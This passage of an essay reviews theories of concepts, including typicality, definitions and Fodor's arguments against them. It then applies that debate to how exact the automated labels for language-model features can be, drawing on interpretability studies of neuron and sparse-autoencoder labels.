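For 36 items, the prediction was badly wrong. Students accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. They apparently gave biology more weight, and appearance less, when deciding membership than when rating typicality. Other exceptions are less informative. Orange juice presumably scored high as a fruit because people associate it with fruit, and lampreys perhaps scored low as fish because few people know them.

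The psychologist Lance Rips tested directly whether people judge membership by similarity. He asked them to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Most (69 per cent) thought it was more similar to a quarter, but most (63 per cent) also thought it was more likely to be a pizza. Hampton replies that PIZZA may have a lower threshold for membership than QUARTER because pizzas vary more in size. In the case of whales, he argues that a prototype can include hidden attributes such as parentage, and that people may weight these more heavily when they decide membership. These replies are reasonable, but a theory that can adjust both thresholds and weights is hard to refute.

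People don't follow biological rules consistently either. Hampton described an animal that had two zebra parents but, because of a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the people he asked said it was really a zebra. Some of the others may have believed that a diet could change an animal's species.

People also seem to treat artifacts and natural kinds differently. Malt attributes doubtful cases among artifacts, such as whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance, to a lack of clear boundaries, and suggests that concepts of natural kinds have something more like a core. An experiment in Hampton's 2024 review fits this. As he and his colleagues replaced the attributes of a church with those of an art gallery, people gradually stopped calling the building a church and began calling it a gallery. When the researchers mixed the attributes of two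 animals, people were reluctant to put the creature in either category.

### Typical odd numbers

Typicality effects also appear in concepts that plainly have definitions, which makes them weaker evidence against the classical theory than they first seemed. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated two of Rosch's experiments with four categories that psychologists had studied before (sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables) and four with clear definitions (odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures). People rated some members as better examples than others in all eight categories, and they were quicker to confirm the better examples in both groups. Adults will say, for instance, that 400 is a better even number than 798.

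In a third experiment, Armstrong and her colleagues tested whether people gave such ratings because they think some numbers are more even than others. They asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The participants judged that it was not for ODD NUMBER and the other defined concepts, but when they then rated the members, they still rated some higher than others.

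An even number is a whole number that divides by two without remainder, and 798 meets that condition as fully as 400 does. Typicality effects therefore occur even for concepts that have definitions, so finding them doesn't show that a concept lacks one. Rosch and Mervis's letter strings are another example. Every string in the table above contains M or Q, and no string in the contrasting category contains either. That difference gives a short, exact rule for sorting the twelve strings, yet the students still found some strings more typical than others.

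Armstrong and colleagues outline an explanation in which a concept has two parts. The core determines what belongs, and it may be a definition. The identification procedure is a quick way to recognise likely members by easily noticed attributes. Hampton discusses the example of GRANDMOTHER. A grandmother is any mother of a parent, but people picture someone with white hair who sits in a rocking chair and bakes cookies. A woman who fits that picture seems a more typical grandmother, but a forty-year-old with dark hair whose daughter has just had a baby is just as much a grandmother. On this account, ratings and response times mostly reflect the identification procedure and are weak evidence about the core.

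This answers the argument from typicality completely, and even Hampton now accepts that typicality is little help in deciding whether a concept has a definition. But it doesn't show that other concepts have definitional cores. Nobody has stated one for FURNITURE, though mathematicians can state the core of ODD NUMBER in a line. Armstrong and her colleagues went on to argue that lists of attributes are too poor to describe mental categories in general. That counts against definitions made of attributes as much as against prototypes, so they were not defending the classical theory.

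### What the disagreement still shows

McCloskey and Glucksberg asked students whether bookends are furniture, a question that a concept's core is supposed to settle, so their main results don't depend on typicality ratings. Someone who hesitates over whether 447 is odd can apply the definition and be sure, but the students who hesitated over bookends seem to have had no comparable definition to apply.

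A concept with doubtful cases can still have a definition if the definition is itself vague. The definition of "bachelor", for example, is vague because it contains the word "adult". But some classical theorists require a definition to settle every case. Laurence and Margolis also admit that this defence is hard to apply to furniture. Until somebody produces a definition of furniture, we can't say which part of it makes carpets a doubtful case.

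Another defence is that people waver because they don't know enough, but an experiment that Hampton describes in his 2024 review makes this less plausible. On this view, being unsure whether bookends are furniture may be like being unsure whether a whale is a fish, which biologists have settled. Hampton and his colleagues asked some people simply whether things belonged to a category, and let others separate clear cases from unclear ones. If there were a definite zone of unclear cases, people should have been more consistent in the second task, but they weren't. They did become more consistent on general knowledge statements when they could mark an answer as uncertain. People apparently have a fairly stable sense of which facts they don't know, but not of which things are borderline furniture, so doubts about furniture don't look like ordinary ignorance of a fact.

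Other evidence against definitions is also independent of typicality. Jerrold Katz made FURNITURE one of the components of CHAIR, which implies that every chair is furniture. Hampton found that people agree that a chair is a type of furniture and that a child's car seat is a type of chair, but typically deny that a car seat is furniture. They may understand "chairs are furniture" the way they understand "tigers have stripes", as a generalization that allows exceptions. In that case, chairs are usually furniture but don't have to be. Hampton also interviewed people at length about the meanings of eight category words and found attributes that could serve as necessary conditions for only four of them. His interviewees could not say which attributes these were.

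### How many versions of a concept are there?

The lasting differences between people may also mean that a single word expresses many slightly different concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count them. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked each about one animal or one American politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, and answered each one twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases.

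A statistical model then sorted the people who had the same word into groups with similar answers, favouring few groups unless the answers clearly supported more. With up to about a hundred people per word, it found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, Marti and her colleagues used a method that ecologists use to count species. If many species turn up only once in a sample, there are probably many more that didn't turn up at all. They conclude that there are at least ten to thirty versions of a common noun's meaning in the population. For the animals, the chance that two random people share the same version ranged from about 14 to 70 per cent. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly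 everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between different people averaged 50 per cent and was as low as 33 per cent for some words. But if a share p of people choose one of two answers, the chance that two random people agree is p² + (1 – p)², which is at least 50 per cent, so the reported figures can't be simple rates of agreement. The number of versions is better evidence because the grouping doesn't rely on these figures.

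That number depends on what counts as a different concept. The model assumes that people who share a concept agree with each other about as often as one person repeats his own answers, so it tends to treat any steady difference in judgment as a difference in concept. Two people might disagree about whether a finch is more like a chicken or an eagle and still agree about which birds in the garden are finches. The study therefore provides little evidence about where the boundaries of categories lie, but it does show that people who use the same word associate different things with it and hardly notice. Participants tended to guess that about two thirds of others would answer as they had, even on questions where almost nobody did.

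### Clear cases and doubtful ones

The answers to McCloskey and Glucksberg's questions show the boundaries most clearly. Of the 482 items Hampton analysed, 120 received "yes" more than 95 per cent of the time and 38 less than 5 per cent of the time. The other 324, about two thirds, fell in between. The lists contained many doubtful items, so this proportion doesn't apply to things in general. Hampton thinks that most objects fall clearly into one class or another.

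An everyday category can thus have many undisputed members but no sharp boundary. It is unclear whether bookends are furniture, but people still agree that chairs are and cucumbers are not. The share of people who accept a thing as a member falls gradually as the thing becomes less typical. Anyone can measure this share by asking enough people, so it may also be useful for judging labels.

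## What were Fodor's arguments against definitions, and do they hold?

Jerry Fodor thought that even words like "kill" have no definition, although "cause to die" seems an obvious one. He didn't rely on typicality to show this. People hesitate over whether bookends are furniture, but not over whether a man who shot his brother dead has killed him. *Against definitions* (Fodor, Garrett and colleagues, 1980) goes through the things that definitions were supposed to explain and argues that each has a better explanation without them. Its three main arguments concern reference, inference and how people understand sentences.

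Many cognitive scientists thought the paper had settled the matter. *In defense of definitions* (Pitt, 1999) quotes a 1989 remark that people often cited that earlier paper as the "death knell" for theories that break word meanings into parts. Pitt, a philosopher, thinks all three arguments fail. He is right about most of this, but his defense often preserves something less than a definition.

### Reference

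Defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" settles what "bachelor" refers to only if something else settles what "unmarried" and "man" refer to. Those words may have definitions too, but the chain of definitions has to end at words that have none, which philosophers call primitive. A theory of reference built on definitions therefore needs a separate account of how primitive words refer to things.

The traditional account came from empiricists such as Locke, who thought that the primitives stand for sensations. Fodor and his colleagues replied that nobody has convincingly defined an ordinary word in purely sensory terms. For example, Laurence and Margolis quote Locke's analysis of a lie as sounds that stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, joined by affirmation or negation in a way that doesn't match the ideas themselves. Locke left the rest of the analysis to the reader, but SPEAKER and AFFIRMATION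 are no closer to sensation than LIE is. Fodor and his colleagues concluded that definitions may play no part in explaining how language relates to the world.

Pitt replies that a definition can limit what a word refers to without connecting it to anything in the world. We don't need to know how "male" and "parent" get their reference to know that "father" and "male parent" must apply to the same people. He also points out that Fodor's view has the same problem on a larger scale. If no simple word has a definition, then thousands of words, rather than a few, need some other connection with the world. If Fodor can explain how those thousands refer, a defender of definitions can use the same explanation for the few.

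The argument from reference therefore fails, except against Locke's hope of building every concept out of sensations, which many later defenders of definitions had already given up.

### Inference

On the classical theory, people can infer "man" from "bachelor" because the concept BACHELOR contains the concept MAN. Fodor and his colleagues gave two inferences that seem just as safe but don't depend on one concept containing another.

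People infer "The sky is coloured" from "The sky is blue". If this inference depended on a definition of "blue", there would be some further condition F such that being blue is the same as being coloured and F. "Bachelor" has such a condition, since a bachelor is a man who is unmarried. But nobody can name what must be added to "coloured" to get "blue", except blueness itself. Citing a band of wavelengths doesn't help, because people made the inference long before anybody measured light.

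The other inference goes from "John killed Mary" to "Mary died". Replacing "killed" with "caused to die" doesn't fully explain it, because logic alone doesn't lead from "John caused Mary to die" to "Mary died". That step depends on the meaning of "cause", and it is doubtful that "cause" has a definition. Fodor and his colleagues proposed instead that people follow rules connecting whole words. Logicians call these rules meaning postulates. One rule leads from "x killed y" to "y died" and another from "x is blue" to "x is coloured", and neither requires a word's meaning to have parts.

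Pitt accepts that "blue" has no definition but argues that its meaning still has structure. He draws on a distinction the logician W. E. Johnson made in 1921, on which red, blue and green are different ways of being coloured rather than colour with an extra ingredient. So the meaning of "blue" may contain the meaning of "coloured" even though no list of conditions adds up to "blue". Pitt calls a word primitive if nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for it, and simple if its meaning contains no other meanings, so "blue" would be primitive but not simple.

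The distinction is sound, but accepting it means conceding the point about definitions. Jerrold Katz, who analysed CHAIR into components such as FURNITURE, gave each colour word a "distinguisher", a marker that separates blue from red but has no content of its own. Using such a marker is hard to distinguish from admitting that nobody can say how blue differs from red.

Pitt's objection to meaning postulates is stronger. A postulate can license "Bob is blue, so Bob is coloured", but another can license "Bob has two parents, so Bob has fewer than six parents", which follows from arithmetic, not from what "parent" means. Postulates also leave too much unexplained. "Father" means the same as "male parent", "male father" is redundant, and every father is male. If FATHER has MALE and PARENT as parts, that one fact explains all three, whereas with postulates each is a separate fact about English.

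In the 1950s, W. V. O. Quine raised a more general doubt about whether any sentence is true because of its meaning alone. Philosophers call such sentences analytic, and the usual example is "Bachelors are unmarried". Every definition produces some, so if there are no analytic truths, there are no definitions. Quine argued that evidence never bears on one sentence by itself, and that people could in principle give up any sentence if doing so made the rest of their beliefs fit experience better. For example, "A straight line is the shortest distance between two points" seemed true by definition until physicists adopted theories in which space is curved. Hilary Putnam added that we could even discover that cats are not animals. Fodor agreed with Quine, and *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (Rey, 2018) lists the rejection of analyticity among Fodor's main proposals. Laurence and Margolis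 are less convinced, because the examples come mostly from science. If a man sincerely says that he killed his father and that his father is alive and well, he most likely means something odd by "kill". They also note that Quine mainly attacked the idea that people can know analytic truths without evidence. Linguists could still find out what words mean by ordinary research. So Quine's doubt doesn't rule out definitions, but anyone who proposes one has to show that it reflects the word's meaning and not just a belief that everybody holds.

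### Do people take words apart to understand them?

If word meanings have parts, words with more parts may take more effort to understand. The psychologist Walter Kintsch tested this in 1974 with pairs such as "convince" and "believe". "Convince" plausibly means "cause to believe", so it should take more effort than "believe". People listened to a sentence for its meaning and responded as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. An earlier study had found that people respond more slowly when the sound follows a rare word, presumably because they are still processing the word. Kintsch used words of similar frequency in sentences such as "The doctor was convinced only by his visitor's pallor" and "The story was believed only by the most gullible listeners". People responded as quickly after "convinced" as after "believed".

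Laurence and Margolis don't think this should worry a defender of definitions much. People may have used "convince" so often that they handle its definition as a single unit. Or the definition may be a readiness to draw certain inferences, so that someone who hears "convinced" can infer "believed" but need not do so at that moment.

Fodor and his colleagues wanted a test that would avoid such replies, and they adapted one from the psychologist Willem Levelt. People read a sentence and judge how closely two of its words are related in it. In "John drove to the store and walked home", Levelt's participants judged "John" as closely related to "walked" as to "drove". Fodor and his colleagues took this to show that the judgments reflect underlying grammar and not just the visible arrangement of the words. (Pitt objects that "John" may simply be the visible subject of both verbs.)

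They then considered "John killed Mary" and "John hit Mary". The two sentences look alike, with John as subject and Mary as object. But if "kill" means "cause to die", the meaning of the first has two clauses:

JOHN CAUSED (MARY DIED)

Here John and Mary belong to different clauses, while in "John hit Mary" they belong to the same one. People should therefore judge the words "John" and "Mary" less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary".

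The researchers first checked that the method could detect differences of this kind. In "John persuaded Mary to leave", Mary is the person John persuaded. In "John expected Mary to leave", John expected an event, and Mary belongs only to the clause about leaving. Participants judged the two names more closely related in the sentence with "persuaded". They also judged "men" and "left" more closely related in "All of the men left" than in "None of the men left", although the two sentences have the same grammar and differ only in meaning. But when Fodor and his colleagues compared verbs like "kill" with verbs like "hit", they found no reliable difference. They concluded that, apart from a few words such as "bachelor" and "uncle", simple words generally have no definitional structure.

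Pitt objects that the sentences used to check the method all differed in ways unrelated to definitions. The method could detect those differences but not the parts inside a word's meaning. If so, finding no difference for "kill" is not evidence about whether its meaning has parts. But testing "kill" without any check on the method would have been no better, because nobody could have interpreted a failure to find a difference.

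This reply is a little too easy, because Pitt's objection would count against every test for something disputed. Any such test has to be checked on undisputed cases. The researchers needed an undisputed case with the same structure they were looking for inside "kill".

Gergely and Bever (1985) supplied one in *Az okozást kifejező igék mentális reprezentációja*, a Hungarian paper on the mental representation of causative verbs. They compared "the baby spilled the juice in his cup" with "the baby caused the juice in his cup to spill". The second sentence has two clauses on any theory, because both are explicit in its wording. If relatedness depends on clause structure, people should judge "baby" and "juice" less closely related in that sentence. People did not judge them less related, and the results leaned slightly the other way.

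That experiment also found no difference, so it too could have missed a real one. The same participants showed only a weak contrast between "persuaded" and "expected", which was not statistically significant at the usual level. But Gergely and Bever also showed that the judgments depend on what the sentences mean. People found "Steve" and "plane" more closely related in "Steve took the plane to New York" than in "Steve took a plane to New York", which has the same structure. In another experiment, 11 people ranked 12 verbs in sentences such as "Tom … Jim to buy a newspaper" by how related Tom and Jim seemed. Six of the verbs, including "persuade" and "coax", imply that Tom changed what Jim intended to do, while the other six, including "allow" and "ask", don't. The average rank was 4.90 for verbs like "persuade" and 8.15 for verbs like "allow", where 1 is the closest relation, and every verb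 in the first group ranked closer than every verb in the second.

People apparently judge how definite and direct the relation is between the things the words stand for. Killing somebody is about as direct as hitting him, so we would expect similar ratings whether or not the meaning of "kill" has parts. The best-known experiment against definitions therefore provides almost no evidence against them.

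### Structure without a definition

Some later experiments did find that verbs with more complex meanings take longer to understand. *Event templates in the lexical representations of verbs* (McKoon and Macfarland, 2002) assigned each verb a template showing the kind of event it describes. "Hit" has the template `x (ACT)`, in which something acts. "Break" has the template `a CAUSE (x (BECOME IN STATE))`, in which one thing causes another to change. People took longer to recognise verbs with more complex templates as words and to process sentences containing them. *Verbs in the lexicon* (2011) found the same when it compared verbs like "crack" and "smash" with verbs like "kick" and "kiss". *Processing correlates of lexical semantic complexity* (Gennari and Poeppel, 2003) found that verbs for events take longer than verbs for states.

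Gruber and Gibson (2004) object that the sentences in such comparisons also differ in plausibility, and people read implausible sentences more slowly. This is a good reason to be cautious about the sentence experiments. It is a weaker objection to the experiments in which people decided whether a string of letters was a word, since those used no sentences. On balance, the timing studies favour the view that the meanings of some verbs have parts, though Kintsch found no sign of them.

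These parts don't amount to definitions. "Break" and "fade" have the same kind of template, so the template can't distinguish breaking from fading. McKoon and Macfarland themselves call it only a skeleton of the verb's meaning. The linguist Ray Jackendoff raised a similar problem for nouns, which Laurence and Margolis describe. "Duck" and "goose" share components such as ANIMATE and NONHUMAN, but adding a component like LONG NECK to complete the definition of "goose" seems absurd. Jackendoff suggested adding a mental model of the bird's shape. But a goose may not look like one, and some other animal may look exactly like a goose.

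"Cause to die" fails as a definition of "kill" for a related reason. Gergely and Bever discuss a man called Floyd who makes Mary drop a glass by tickling her. Floyd causes the glass to drop, but he doesn't drop it. Verbs like "drop" usually require more direct causation than "cause" does, and linguists have not been able to state exactly how direct. *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs* (1986) therefore proposes that such verbs have parts but no definition, and that the rest of their meaning comes from a culturally typical picture of the event, which varies with the context.

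This is a reasonable conclusion about many words. If so, Pitt is right about their structure and Fodor is mostly right about definitions. Pitt's best examples, such as "father", come from the small set of words that Fodor and his colleagues were willing to treat as exceptions.

### Why Fodor rejected prototypes too

Fodor thought prototypes were no better than definitions. His 1998 book *Concepts* rests on the principle that having one concept never requires having any other. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, explain that he used this principle against definitions, prototypes and the view that concepts are abstractions from systems of belief. If concepts were definitions, nobody could have BACHELOR without having MAN, and if they were prototypes, nobody could have BIRD without having concepts for birds' usual attributes.

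His best-known argument against prototypes doesn't need this principle. People can think about endlessly many things they have never thought about before, apparently because they combine concepts they already have. This is called compositionality, and it works only if the parts of a combined concept determine what the whole is. If concepts are prototypes, the prototype of PET FISH should therefore follow from the prototypes of PET and FISH. A typical pet is furry and affectionate. A typical fish is grey, medium-sized and wild. A typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured and lives in a bowl, so it is a poor example of both. (Laurence and Margolis note that nobody had tested these descriptions experimentally, though they are very plausible.)

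Some early prototype theorists gave each thing a degree of membership in a category, between 0 and 1, and took its degree in a combination of two categories to be the lower of its degrees in each. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith found counterexamples in 1981. Suppose a striped apple is striped to degree 0.8 but an apple only to degree 0.3. By this rule it is a striped apple only to degree 0.3, although nothing could be a better striped apple. It is also a non-apple to degree 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the rule makes it both an apple and a non-apple to degree 0.3, when the degree should be 0 because nothing can be both.

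Smith, Osherson and two colleagues did better in 1988 with a model in which an adjective changes one part of a noun's prototype. In the model, the prototype of RED APPLE is the prototype of APPLE with its colour set to red and made more important. People rated how typical various things were of RED VEGETABLE, ROUND FRUIT and similar concepts, and the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.70 with their ratings. But the model has trouble with WOODEN SPOON, because people expect wooden spoons to be larger than metal ones and to be used for cooking, and it doesn't work for PET FISH at all.

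James Hampton's solution is that people know from experience what pet fish are like. Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that this turns prototypes into idioms, like "kick the bucket", whose meaning a learner can't work out from the words. They argued that concepts can't be idioms, because anyone can tell from the concept alone that a pet fish is a pet and a fish, so concepts aren't prototypes.

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who defends prototypes, answers in his 2002 book *Furnishing the Mind* that the argument sets too strict a requirement. Prototypes need only be capable of combining in a regular way, and people can use that ability when they have nothing better. Nobody has seen an orange elephant, but most people can picture a typical one by changing the colour of an ordinary elephant. When people have met examples or know something relevant, they use that knowledge. This is a good answer to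 PET FISH, because a theory of concepts should allow people to draw on the goldfish they have seen.

It works less well for concepts that have no prototype. Fodor's example is grandmothers most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists, and Laurence and Margolis add NOT A WOLF and FROG OR LAMP. Fodor and Lepore also claimed that nobody has a prototype for pet fish that live in Armenia and have recently swallowed their owners. Laurence and Margolis disagree, because such a fish would have to be large, which makes a white shark a better example than a goldfish. Their point about the fish is fair, but it is hard to see what a typical non-wolf would be.

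A prototype theorist can answer Fodor's objection by saying that a concept also has a core, as Armstrong and her colleagues proposed, and that people combine concepts by combining their cores. But if the core is a definition, all the problems with definitions return, and the prototype is only an optional aid to recognising things. Prototypes may well help people sort the things they meet, but by themselves they don't explain what a concept applies to.

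### Smallpox, gold and elms

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that people can refer to a kind of thing even if they know very little about it or are badly wrong about it. Laurence and Margolis give the example of smallpox, which people once attributed to evil spirits, divine punishment or bad blood. Those people were wrong about smallpox. If their beliefs had formed their definition of it, they would instead have been right about some other disease, one that evil spirits really cause. So something other than a definition made of their deepest beliefs about smallpox let them think about it.

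Ignorance raises the same problem as error. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he wondered whether a tree was an elm, he was still wondering about elms. Whatever description he had in mind, perhaps "a large deciduous tree", fitted beeches equally well. Familiar attributes may also be inessential. Gold would still be gold if some new gas in the air changed its colour, and it already loses its usual colour when it becomes a vapour.

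Prototypes are even more vulnerable here than definitions. People agree that a tame, toothless, three-legged albino tiger is a tiger, though it doesn't fit anybody's prototype, and that a convincing toy tiger isn't one, though it fits much better. If a concept applied to whatever people put under it, mistakes would be impossible. A traveller who took a vine for a snake would be right, because she had put it under SNAKE.

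Kripke and Putnam proposed that a word's history and the world, rather than a definition, determine what the word refers to. On their account, people applied the word "gold" to samples of a metal, others learned the word from them, and it refers to everything of the same kind as the samples. One difficulty is that anyone who points at a cat also points at a mammal and a living thing. Something has to determine which of these kinds the word refers to, and the obvious candidate is the speaker's description of the kind. Philosophers also disagree about how far the account extends beyond proper names and natural kinds. Games and furniture, for example, may have no hidden nature for experts to discover.

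The argument is strong for natural kinds, but it is easy to overstate. Something is gold exactly when its atoms have 79 protons. Kripke and Putnam showed that people can have the concept GOLD without knowing that condition. So a concept may contain no definition even though scientists can say precisely what its instances have in common.

### Concepts without parts

Fodor concluded that concepts such as DOG have no parts. This view, conceptual atomism, sounds extreme because other theories use a concept's parts to explain how people learn and apply it. Fodor thought a concept gets its content from its link to the world. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) describes the underlying view as holding that content consists only of causal or lawful relations between mental states and the world. On this view, DOG is about dogs because dogs reliably cause people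 to think DOG.

The obvious objection is that things other than dogs also cause people to think DOG. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a blow to the head. Laurence and Margolis describe a horse that looks like a cow on a dark, foggy night. If horses in fog reliably cause people to think COW, a simple causal theory implies that COW means "cow or horse in fog", so a person who takes the horse for a cow has made no mistake.

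Fodor's solution was to rank the causal links. Horses that look like cows make people think COW only because cows do. If cows didn't cause the thought, those horses wouldn't either, but cows would still cause it even if no horse did. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. COW refers to cows because the other links depend on the link between cows and the thought. On this theory, a person can be wrong about nearly everything about cows and still think about them, as long as that link holds. Fodor (2004) also rejected the view that having a concept is a kind of know-how.

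This explains ignorance and error well, but it makes learning hard to explain. Someone who already has MALE and PARENT could learn FATHER by combining them, but a concept without parts can't be learned that way, and Fodor saw no other way to learn one. He therefore accepted that people are born with most of the concepts that single words express, apparently including BROCCOLI and CARBURETOR. Few others agreed. Stringer (2012) reports experiments with children as young as two years and ten months and concludes that children acquire the concepts behind words piece by piece, so the concepts must have pieces. That doesn't quite follow, since a child who learns more about pouring may be adding beliefs about it rather than parts of POUR. Still, carburetors are a recent invention, and most readers will reasonably take an innate CARBURETOR as a sign that the argument is flawed.

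Laurence and Margolis suggest, as a compromise, that a concept may have no parts itself but be linked in memory to several kinds of structure. DOG could be linked to a prototype for recognising dogs quickly, to beliefs about what dogs have inside them, and in some cases to a definition. This keeps Fodor's explanation of how people with different beliefs can think about the same thing, without giving up what psychologists have learned about how people sort things into categories. It leaves open how the unstructured concept comes to refer to things in the world.

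### Undefinable and vague

Fodor's arguments, unlike Wittgenstein's remarks about games, don't imply that concepts have blurred edges. For Fodor, the concept COW applies to whatever has the property of being a cow, and it is as sharp or as blurred as that property. Lacking a definition doesn't affect how sharp the concept is, and "bachelor" is vague even though it has one.

Even a defender of the classical theory has to accept that some concepts are sharp but undefined. Every chain of definitions ends in primitives, which are concepts without definitions, and a definition made of vague parts will normally be vague too. So if EVEN NUMBER is sharp, its primitives must also be sharp. For example, "zero" and "the next number" are undefined in the standard axioms of arithmetic, but it is clear which number comes after seven.

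Outside mathematics, natural kinds provide the best examples. A goldsmith in 1700 could not have said what distinguishes gold from everything else. If Kripke and Putnam are right, his word nonetheless applied to the same metal as ours, and each atom in his workshop either was gold or was not. (Whether a nine-carat ring counts as gold is a less tidy question.)

The disagreement over whether bookends are furniture is therefore evidence that FURNITURE is vague, and the failure to define "paint" is evidence that PAINT has no definition, but a concept's vagueness is not evidence that it lacks a definition, or vice versa. The difference matters for labels because a feature with a fixed threshold is either active on an input or not, so its extension is sharp whether or not a short English description fits it.

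## Why do some researchers want exact feature labels, and how do they try to get them?

The set of inputs that activate a feature has a sharp boundary, so some exact description of the feature must exist, though it may be too long for anyone to read. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that sparse autoencoders lose much of what is in a model's activations. When researchers put the rebuilt activations back into a language model, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's project to label the neurons of GPT-2, agreed in a reply and also asked for exact labels. He proposed judging autoencoders by whether people can give "necessary and sufficient explanations" of when each feature is active, using the words philosophers use for the conditions in a definition.

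Gao had already noticed that the labels in OpenAI's GPT-2 project were too broad, and OpenAI credits him as the first to do so.

### Good scores and bad labels

GPT-4 used each of the 307,200 labels to predict its neuron's activity, and more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its label, saw how the neuron responded, and revised the label. Suits had arrived at his definition of a game in much the same way.

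To check whether the highest-scoring labels were accurate, Huang and colleagues drew 300 at random from those that scored at least 0.8 and tested them against the definitional standard. To find false matches, they had another model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To find omissions, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label fitted it. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" and active on part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The researchers had removed ambiguous sentences from the test, so borderline cases of the words in the labels can't explain much of the shortfall.

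A label can be imprecise and still get a high score. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the label's precision is 0.5. But OpenAI's score used only ten passages per neuron, five with its strongest activity and five chosen at random. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

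Among the 300 labels, those that GPT-4 scored higher did not tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was –0.1). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because GPT-4 gave all 300 scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would hide most of any real relationship.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model does. For example, if a neuron carries the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its value with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran tests like this on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, the neurons with the best labels had about as much effect as neurons picked at random, so the labels were little help in choosing which neurons to edit. Neurons picked directly for being active on the right words had far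 more effect.

Huang and her colleagues attribute part of the problem to the vagueness of English. One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. A reader of 300,000 automated labels can't ask what was meant, as they could in a conversation.

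Even a label offered as a hypothesis should be clear enough to be proved wrong, and "pizza and related food items" is not. If the neuron turns out to be inactive on "lasagne", nobody can say whether that counts against the label. This also weakens a common defence of loose labels, reported in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), that automated labels are only hypotheses about the concepts that features might correspond to.

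Researchers could restrict labels to a carefully defined subset of English. Huang and colleagues argue that people would need training to read such labels, and that it may be better to use a notation that already has strict rules, such as a programming language.

### What a loose label can hide

The strongest reason for wanting exact labels is that people rely on them, since nobody can look through the activating examples of a hundred thousand features. Someone who uses a wrong label usually still gets an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong.

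Researchers can use a label to predict when a feature will be active. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing better labels, gives two examples of labels that failed at this, both from Neuronpedia, a public website of features. One feature had a label about instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. It responded to a single programming language, Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label presumably fitted every example its writer had seen. Anybody who used this feature to detect such verbs in general would have missed nearly all of them.

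Researchers also compare labels to find features that do the same job. Loose labels cause mistakes here, because two features that respond to the same thing may have different labels, and two that respond to different things may share one. McCann (2026) studied the second problem in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* and calculated that the average label supplies only 70 per cent of the information needed to identify its feature. For example, identifying one feature among 24,576 takes about 14.6 bits, so a label that supplied 70 per cent of that would fit about 21 features equally well.

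The usual scores can't reveal this problem. In detection, most of the passages that don't activate the feature are about unrelated subjects, so twenty features that respond to different kinds of legal text can all score well with the label "legal text". McCann proposes testing each label against the feature's closest neighbours instead. Labels that met the definitional standard would solve the problem, because two features could then share a label only if they were active on exactly the same inputs.

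Labels also matter to researchers who trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another to produce some behaviour. Researchers interpret a circuit largely by reading the labels of its features, so one bad label can change the interpretation of the whole circuit. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Regexes* that recent work on circuits still needed skilled people to relabel features by hand.

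Exact labels would help people understand circuits less than their supporters might hope, because the definitional standard covers only the inputs on which a feature is active. To understand a circuit, people also need to know what the feature does to the output. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron active on full stops could be making the model capitalise the next word, or it could be counting sentences. "Full stops" is an exact label in both cases. Similarly, Huang and colleagues mention that a neuron in an early layer may detect a number, while one in a middle layer compares two numbers.

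Auditors may use labels to decide which parts of a model to examine. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes tests in which an AI agent or a simple search chose neurons by their automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their contribution to the model's output. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in deliberately retrained models. An auditor who searches only by label will miss a relevant neuron if its label is misleading, and cannot tell this from there being no such neuron.

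But Shone and Dunlap got useful results with ordinary, inexact descriptions. Their method also used the activating passages, so an inexact description could still lead to the right neuron. The argument for exact labels is therefore strongest when people or programs act on a label without checking it.

### Stricter instructions for labels in English

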